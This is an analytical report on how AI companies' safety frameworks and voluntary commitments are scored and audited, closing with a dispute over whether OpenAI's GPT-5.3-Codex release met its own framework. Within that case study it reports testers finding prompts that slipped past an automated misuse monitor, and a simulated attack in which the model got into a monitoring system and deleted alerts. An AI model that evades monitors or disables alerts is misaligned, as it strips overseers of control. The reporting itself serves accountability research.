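The twelve AI safety frameworks are few and short enough for people to read closely. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has read them in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; updated March 2026) scores all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

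Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in every area, at least in words. The researchers give 0% if the framework does not mention the subject, 100% if there is almost no room for improvement, and otherwise 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. They give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They then take a weighted average within each of four dimensions and average the four results equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions, which gives it an overall score of 34%, the highest of any company.

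| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Median | Highest company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and thresholds to match | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
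| Risk governance | Who decides, who oversees them, and what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

OpenAI came a close second with 33%, eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less, and Cohere came last with 8%. Risk identification had the lowest median score of any dimension, largely because no company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. Even a company that copied the best passages from all its rivals would score only 28% on risk analysis, less than it would on any other dimension. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

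These percentages do not measure the share of necessary safety work that a company does. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, and they think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also mix specificity with coverage. A company that wrote one exact threshold and left out everything else would rightly score badly, even though its threshold was not vague.

SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks. It gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at a much wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's result reflects Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and Google DeepMind's repeated use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It does not show that Meta does more risk modelling or monitoring. Stelling and colleagues accept that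 they may underrate careful companies that write little down, and overrate companies that write detailed promises and ignore them. They also did not judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

There are smaller reasons for caution too. The line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is a matter of judgement. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another for the fourth, then two more reviewed the results. Having two people score everything independently would have been a stronger check, though SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can challenge them. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which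 the company has since replaced.

### Scoring three clauses

Scoring clauses one at a time is more useful to an auditor than an overall percentage because it shows which promises can be checked. The auditor can ask five yes-or-no questions about each clause: whether it names a responsible person or body (not just the company as a whole), specifies a trigger, specifies an action, sets a deadline, and promises public evidence that the company acted.

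The first clause in the table below comes from xAI's framework of August 2025. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI barred itself from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The other two clauses come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties. In the second clause, OpenAI states that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" for the risks its models create. In the third, it promises to publish any material change to the document, with a justification, within 30 days.

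| Item | xAI's honesty limit | OpenAI's "appropriate" safeguards | OpenAI's record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | No | No | Yes: the legal department oversees updates |
| Trigger | Yes: a score above 50% | No | Yes: a material update |
| Action | Yes: do not deploy | No: the clause does not define "appropriate" | Yes: publish the changes and reasons |
| Deadline | Yes: before deployment | No | Yes: 30 days |
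| Public proof | No | No | Yes: a changelog |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The zero is a little harsh, because OpenAI soon adds a firmer promise not to deploy a model without further measures if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels. A generous scorer would find a trigger, an action and a deadline in that promise and give it the same three points as xAI's limit. To prevent this, a trigger should count only if an outsider could recognise it, at least with the test results in hand. Anyone who sees a MASK score can tell whether it is above xAI's 50% limit, but only OpenAI can tell when a risk exceeds the level it considers acceptable.

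The table also shows that a promise can be specific without being strict. OpenAI's changelog clause gets full marks, but it doesn't restrict any model, and California's law requires large developers to publish such changes anyway. xAI's limit would allow the company to release a model that lied 49% of the time, but people can catch a breach. A week after xAI published the limit, Gallagher could accuse the company of exceeding it, and readers could follow the argument.

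A single clause can be partly exact and partly loose. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's models can cross the threshold for automating AI research in two ways. The first is that they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, twice its rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

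Anthropic is less firm about what it will do at that point. It commits to some measures, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. But it lists the most demanding measures, including a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to them.

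A promise can be both strict and vague, like OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model it rates Critical. A useful scorecard would therefore score how exact a promise is separately from how much it would constrain the company.

### One document for the law, another for everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept their older voluntary framework and written a separate one to satisfy California's SB 53 and other rules. Anyone scoring specificity has to decide which document to read, and the choice matters because the legal duty to comply applies most clearly to the one a company designates to satisfy those rules.

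OpenAI's two documents define the top level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but the consequences differ:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | OpenAI's framework under California law, and its public summary for the EU's code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
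| Top cyber level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| What OpenAI promises at that level | To halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The legal document goes further in some ways. It covers smaller disasters and adds manipulation of the public to the list of risks, although OpenAI calls its work on that exploratory. It also sets several deadlines that outsiders can track. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the EU code, it promises to make and carry out a plan to fix the problem.

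Most of the exact promises in the legal document are about paperwork. OpenAI does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, and it says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The document alone would give little basis for the dispute over whether OpenAI halted work on Astra, because it contains no promise to halt.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy was at the time, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. SaferAI's choice of document lends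 this criticism some support. It had to pick one of Anthropic's two frameworks to score, and it picked the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as the more comprehensive.

Anthropic and OpenAI say their legal compliance documents and voluntary safety policies serve different purposes. Anthropic said it would use its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its older, voluntary policy would set out what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. It has since said it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most central measures and not expand it to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI says its legal document meets "baseline" requirements, and that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to develop its own approach, including where its practices go further than the law.

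Whether this is a good arrangement depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. If they would have submitted their voluntary frameworks to the regulator unchanged, the split has kept the law from covering their most demanding promises. But they might have cut those frameworks down to whatever their lawyers would accept, in which case the split has preserved some ambitious public promises. This second possibility is plausible because exact promises carry legal risk under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, which gives lawyers another reason to be careful.

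Something similar may have happened with climate reporting. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) calculates the cheap talk index for the 50 large companies in the EURO STOXX 50 before and after EU rules made detailed sustainability reports compulsory. The median share of vague commitments rose from 55.0% to 59.2%. Bax and colleagues suggest legal caution and templates as possible reasons. The study covers only one year under the new rules and has no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise. They also cite work by Gehricke, Leippold and Schimanski on New Zealand, where compulsory climate reporting improved the quality of disclosures, so making reports compulsory evidently does not have to make them vaguer.

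### Whether it is too early for exact promises

Some people think demanding exact promises now would be a mistake. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, says SB 53 is arguably better for not being prescriptive. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write technical standards, but wants an independent body to write them, as one does for accounting rules in the United States.

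Ball's argument is about what legislators should write and doesn't imply that companies should be vague about their own plans. A law that leaves the details to companies only works if the companies then supply some. But Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows why this is hard, because a promise tied to the model's perfect ExploitBench score would have depended on a number that OpenAI's own staff did not trust.

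Promising too much also has a downside. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

The objection is strongest for thresholds and test scores, and much weaker for the rest of a framework. A company does not need better science to say who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, how soon they must decide, or what they will publish afterwards. SaferAI's results fit this distinction. A framework combining the best passages from all twelve companies would score only 28% on risk analysis, where the science is young, but 75% on governance, where the median company scores 20%. Most companies could therefore make their governance commitments far more exact by copying what competitors have already written.

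Companies sometimes know more about their thresholds than they publish. OpenAI says it has determined in advance what levels of test performance would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but its framework doesn't give the levels. OpenAI could publish them as provisional, explain any later changes, and still leave the final decision to human judgement. There may be good security reasons to withhold some details of tests related to biological weapons.

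### Writing for the scorer

Companies can write their promises to score well once they know the scoring method. Suppose ten of a report's 20 commitments are vague, giving it a cheap talk index of 50%. Adding ten exact but trivial commitments, such as dates for staff training, would lower the index to 33% (10 out of 30). Deleting five of the vague commitments would also lower it to 33% (5 out of 15). Neither change would make the company's important promises more exact, and the second would remove some of them. Companies do adjust their wording for algorithms, according to research by Cao and others that Bingler and colleagues cite.

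SaferAI's fixed list of criteria is harder to game in this way. A company that deletes its promise on a listed subject gets 0% for it, and extra promises about unlisted subjects earn nothing. But SaferAI scored only Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the company could have made its compliance framework vague without losing points. Scoring both documents against the same criteria and publishing both results would remove the incentive to keep the compliance framework vague. It would also test the critics' charge that this framework, the binding document, has less substance than the voluntary policy.

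## Scorecards built from what companies publish

Scoring a framework's text shows what a company has promised. The easiest way to find out what it did is to search its own publications for evidence. The most thorough attempt so far covers the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which predate most safety frameworks.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments:

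1. Red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
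7. Research risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy.
8. Apply AI to major social problems and help people learn about it.

The commitments covered only future models. For the July signatories, that meant models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model then available. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, runs a program to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. They judged 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

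For each judgement, the researchers went through the company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They accepted only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company passed if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. If each of them passed about half the pairs, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Their result is therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement:

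(75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.51.

Net Zero Tracker's coders agreed on 94% of their entries, but they had an easier job because a climate pledge usually has a date and a percentage. Much of the disagreement in scoring the White House commitments came from their wording. For example, the White House never defined what a company has to do to "protect children".

### What the study found

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was about 52%. These scores are for 2024 and concern models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which the companies have long since replaced.

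All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence of sharing information, but this accounts for only about seven percentage points of the gap.

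Some scores depend on how the researchers divided the commitments into indicators. The White House let companies either set up new rewards for reporting flaws or add AI systems to an existing reward scheme. The study made each option a separate indicator, so Google, which had done one of them, got half marks. The average score for this commitment was 34%, but eight of the sixteen companies (50%) had publicly kept it as written by doing at least one of the two.

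A company's score rises when promises that don't apply to it are counted as passes. Eight companies whose main models made no images or audio passed all four indicators on marking AI-generated content by default. This commitment had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%, though the companies that did make such models also scored well, at about 84%. The extreme case is Palantir, which mostly builds software on other companies' models. Seven of the 14 passes on its published list of scores are for promises that did not apply to it.

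### What a zero means

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to prove that a company protects its weights, so companies with that score may still protect them.

The 17% is eight passes out of 48 judgements (16 companies on three indicators each). It counts Palantir as three zeros, although the study's list of scores gives Palantir three passes by default because it does not develop frontier models. Without Palantir, there are eight passes and 37 zeros.

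Wang and colleagues published a reason for each zero. In 23 of the 37 cases they found nothing relevant, and in the other 14 they found something that fell short. IBM, for instance, sold this kind of security to clients but had not clearly said that it protected its own models the same way. The average changes a great deal with the treatment of these 37 cases:

| How to treat missing proof | Calculation | Score | Possible true rate |
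|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, with Palantir at zero | 8 / 48 | 17% | – |
| As failure, with Palantir passing by default | 11 / 48 | 23% | – |
| As failure, without Palantir | 8 / 45 | 18% | – |
| As unknown if the researchers found nothing, and as failure if they found weak evidence | 8 / 22 | 36% | 18% to 69% |
| As unknown in all 37 cases | 8 / 8 | 100% | 18% to 100% |

As with the vanished climate targets, the range in the last row is a better answer than any single score. Companies publicly demonstrated 18% of what they had promised on weight security, and the rest can't be verified. The fourth row is too harsh on companies with weak evidence. Meta, for example, said it intended to detect insider threats but didn't show that it had, so we can't tell whether it did.

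### When silence is reasonable

Missing proof is sometimes strong evidence of a broken promise and sometimes almost none. It depends on how likely a company that had kept the promise would be to publish the proof. Suppose *p* is the chance that a company kept its promise, before anyone looks, and *d* is the chance that a company that kept it would publish good evidence. If companies that broke the promise never publish convincing evidence, the chance that a silent company kept it is

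*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 50%. If 90% of companies that kept the promise would publish proof, a company that publishes none has only a 9% chance of having kept it. If only 20% would, the chance is 44%, not much lower than the original 50%.

A company that rewards people for reporting flaws will usually publicize the scheme, because it only works if people know about it, although some schemes are by invitation only. A company may keep its methods for detecting insider threats private, because it has good reason not to tell its own staff how it watches them. Companies may also lack the authority to reveal what they have told a government.

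Another reason for leniency is that only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. A company broke that commitment if it never described its model's limitations, but it could keep any of the other seven without telling the public. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still think it fair to score public evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency.

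They also argue that many companies could reveal more without weakening security, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that it had an insider-risk program, and disclosing this did little to help anyone trying to steal the weights. This is a good reason to expect companies to confirm that a safeguard exists. But outsiders would still learn little about whether it works, because the details that would show this should stay secret.

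Outsiders can also ask companies directly. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did so for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories told her how they had addressed each commitment. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon in December 2024 to request a statement on its progress and gave it about four weeks to reply. Asking lets a company point to a document that the researchers missed, and a refusal to answer is more informative than a failed web search.

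The answers still need checking because companies can overstate their compliance. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the study counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce credited itself for a reward scheme that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

### Scorecards for later promises

The Midas Project (2025), the group Gallagher writes for, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline for publishing a framework. It graded companies on their Seoul commitments and found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled all of them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

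These grades reflect both whether a company published a framework and how good it was. Meta had published one by the deadline, but the Midas Project still listed it among the ten. Readers can't tell from the grade alone whether Meta met the deadline.

AI Lab Watch collects companies' promises on a commitments page, which it says is not connected to its scorecard. An auditor could use the page as a list of promises to check, but the page does not record whether companies kept them.

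The AI Lab Watch scorecard grades companies on what they do about extreme risks, whether or not they promised to do it. In AI Lab Watch's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, writes that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are much better than nothing. The scorecard was last updated in September 2025, so it too is now a historical record.

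The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most current of these scorecards, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered the survey.

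Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
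|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that the leading American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that the documents "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google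 DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally.

Most of the index's grades concern adequacy. The grades for safety frameworks use the same four headings as SaferAI's scores of framework text, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. The risk assessment grades come closer to compliance, because they cover tests that companies have run, not tests they have only promised. One of the ten indicators for information sharing covers the Seoul commitments. If the reviewers weighted those ten equally, it would account for one-sixtieth of the overall grade, so a company could break all its Seoul commitments and lose very few marks.

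The index also treats missing disclosures differently from the White House study. Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety framework, but each got a D− for frameworks. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, which it had summarised for the reviewers. Mistral, which also had no framework, got an F. Alibaba's D− may fairly reflect how well the risks from its models are managed, but it can't show whether the company follows its framework, because it had not published one.

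### How far the scorecards agree

The table below compares the companies that appear most often. The middle two columns are categories from the AI Lab Watch scorecard, as Stein-Perlman (2025) published them.

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Sharing risk information, 2025 | Planning for dangerous AI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 32% | 0% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | 14% | C+ |
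| Google | 77% | 13% | 26% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 0% | 1% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 0% | D+ |
| xAI | – | 28% | 0% | F |

Four companies have both a White House score and a grade in the 2026 index. Their order is the same in both, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top. This agreement could be chance. Four of the 24 possible orders match at least this closely, so two unrelated scorecards would do so one time in six. SaferAI's scores of framework text also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, with Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind.

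Companies' scores differ much more across the scorecards than their rankings do. By one count, Meta kept two-thirds of its White House promises, but it scored zero in both of the AI Lab Watch categories. xAI came close to OpenAI on sharing risk information in 2025, but a year later the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for information sharing and OpenAI a B−. xAI may have become less open in between, but the two categories also differ. The institute's includes how companies lobby on safety laws and whether they publish the standing instructions they give their models.

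Investors have had the same problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same firms ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in what they included for 38%, and differences in weighting for only 6%.

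AI scorecards cover too few companies for such a calculation to mean much, but all three sources are easy to find in them. For example, the 2026 index includes military uses of AI, which the White House commitments do not cover.

Scores can vary even within one study. Google passed the White House indicator on reporting limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI failed it because its system card described several safety problems but not the model's limitations as a whole. Both decisions are defensible, and a different pair of raters could easily have reversed them. Microsoft's total is 73% in the published proceedings and 83% in the text of another version of the paper, a difference of three indicators.

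Weighting matters less here too, though it can change the order of companies with similar scores. In the White House study, the commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for reporting flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Giving all eight commitments equal weight would raise OpenAI from 83% to 85% and lower Anthropic from 80% to 77%. Google would drop from 77% to 72%, just behind Microsoft, which would stay at about 73%.

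Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general opinion of a firm seemed to affect its ratings in particular categories. Experts who grade a famous company in several areas could easily be influenced in the same way. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank, but outsiders can't see whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a B and a D. Wang and colleagues published the reason for each of their scores, which makes the scores much easier to challenge.

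### What a high score leaves open

A company can pass an indicator without its promise having changed anything it does. Meta earned two of its points in the White House study for a research partnership on climate change and a free course on machine learning, both of which it had described in 2022, the year before it signed. The researchers' automated search also went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Counting earlier work is reasonable for checking whether a company does what it said it would do, but it can't show that the promise made a difference.

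Testing whether the promise raised scores would require scoring the same indicators before and after it, for companies that signed and similar companies that did not. Suppose signatories rose from 30% to 52% and the others from 20% to 38%. Signatories improved by 22 points and the others by 18, so the promise could account for about four points. Even this estimate would be uncertain, because companies choose whether to sign. Wang and colleagues found that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%, and they suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

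Scorecards also rely on companies to describe themselves accurately. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about this. Wang and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. This is fair to the companies, but it also lets a company that cares only about its reputation raise its score by writing more.

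OpenAI, for example, passed the indicator on limiting access to model weights because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive files. The description may well be accurate, but OpenAI would have earned the same point even if the service had been badly configured or many employees could bypass it.

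## Checking model releases against the framework's wording

Scorecards combine a year or more of evidence about a company. An outsider can also check whether a company did what its framework required for a single model on the day the model came out. A release check covers much less than a scorecard, but people can argue about its result more productively because the critic and the company are looking at the same sentence. The Midas Project, which publishes its checks on a dashboard called Watchtower, raised or documented most of the disputes below.

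### The procedure

A release check has six steps:

1. Find the version of the framework that was in force on the release date, and save a copy.
2. List the clauses that the release triggers. Some apply to every release, such as a promise to publish test results. Others apply only to a model that has reached a threshold.
3. For each clause, write down which public document ought to show that the company acted.
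4. Look for the document and note its date.
5. Ask the company about anything that is missing, quoting the clause and giving a deadline for the answer.
6. Give each clause one of the six verdicts, and record the evidence and the company's reply beside it.

The first step stops either side from relying on later wording. The third step has to come before the search because, once a document turns up, it is easy to decide that it is what the clause required.

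### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, was then in force. OpenAI did not publish its separate document for California's law until May 2026, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the one the law required OpenAI to follow.

A model's ratings determine which of the framework's clauses apply. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the rating on three tests. The model matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles. It found and exploited flaws in real web applications 90% of the time, up from 87%, and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary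 but not sufficient for a High rating, so it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

The High cyber rating and OpenAI's general promise to publish its results gave an auditor five clauses to check:

| What the framework requires | What OpenAI published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for release | A system card covering all three | Kept |
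| Safeguards against misuse before outside release | A description of refusal training, an automated monitor, account bans and identity checks, with test results | Kept |
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A general description of its security | Not verifiable |
| Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | A statement that the framework did not require them | Disputed |
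| Contributions to better cyberdefence | An offer of its security tool free to some open-source projects, and a program giving defenders access | Kept |

The verdict on misuse concerns whether OpenAI followed its framework, not whether its safeguards were adequate. The safeguards had obvious holes. In 1,375 hours of work, testers found six prompts that got past the automated monitor on every forbidden request in a set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a prompt of its own in about ten hours. But the framework makes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the group found that they did.

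The dispute is about misalignment. The safeguards in OpenAI's framework for models rated High for cybersecurity include "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". This requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is good at hacking could do damage inside the company before any customer uses it.

OpenAI did not say in the system card that it had met this standard. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitor reviewed a model's actions afterwards and could not stop them. OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it explains why its safeguards are good enough, but argued that it did not need one. In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these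 safeguards for a High cyber model only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Within five days, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was confident it had complied. The model had gone through the full testing and governance process, the spokesperson said, and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and thought they did not look ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

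Fortune updated Nolan's article the same day, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the charge and moving the company's reply higher up. An auditor can avoid the need for such changes by recording the developer's reply beside the verdict from the start.

### Testing both readings

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The table that contains the requirement also has a column describing what could go wrong. For a High cyber model, the only misalignment danger in that column is that the model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and the sentence about it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Since the framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", it is reasonable to argue that OpenAI does not need the safeguard when the risk is absent.

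But the requirement itself does not mention autonomy. OpenAI attached conditions such as "for external deployment" to other safeguards in the same column, and could have added one about autonomy here.

OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement nearly redundant. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category. That already covers a model that is both autonomous and High for cybersecurity. The cyber requirement adds something substantial only if it also applies to models that OpenAI has not found to be autonomous. (Someone could also read the autonomy entry as demanding a report for every High model, autonomous or not, which would be worse for OpenAI.)

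At least one careful outside reader tentatively took the critics' view of the clause ten months before the dispute, when nobody yet had a stake in the answer. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch listed misalignment safeguards, with the qualifier "probably", among the things that a High cyber rating would trigger before large-scale internal use.

Under a third interpretation, which fits more of the text than either side's, a High cyber rating always triggers the requirement, but OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI would then be right that autonomy matters, but it would still have had to do something, as its critics say. An appendix to the framework lists lack of autonomy among the arguments that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. As an example of suitable evidence, the appendix gives evaluations of long-range autonomy showing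 that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat requires. OpenAI needed some evidence, but it was free to use another kind, because it calls the appendix illustrative.

### Evidence that the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's evidence was thin. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no robust way to set a threshold for it. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on a version of it, up from 64% for its predecessor, but without a threshold nobody can say what score would have counted as autonomous.

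OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy also overlaps with the ability behind the High cyber rating. The company defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI had rated the model High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from start to finish. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have that doubt and still be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

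In one simulated attack, the model set off the network's alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. Disabling a monitor is the kind of ability the requirement was about, although the attack does not show that the model would do this unprompted, because the point of the exercise was to evade the defences.

Some results support OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, but finishing a long programming task alone falls short of running a cyberattack alone.

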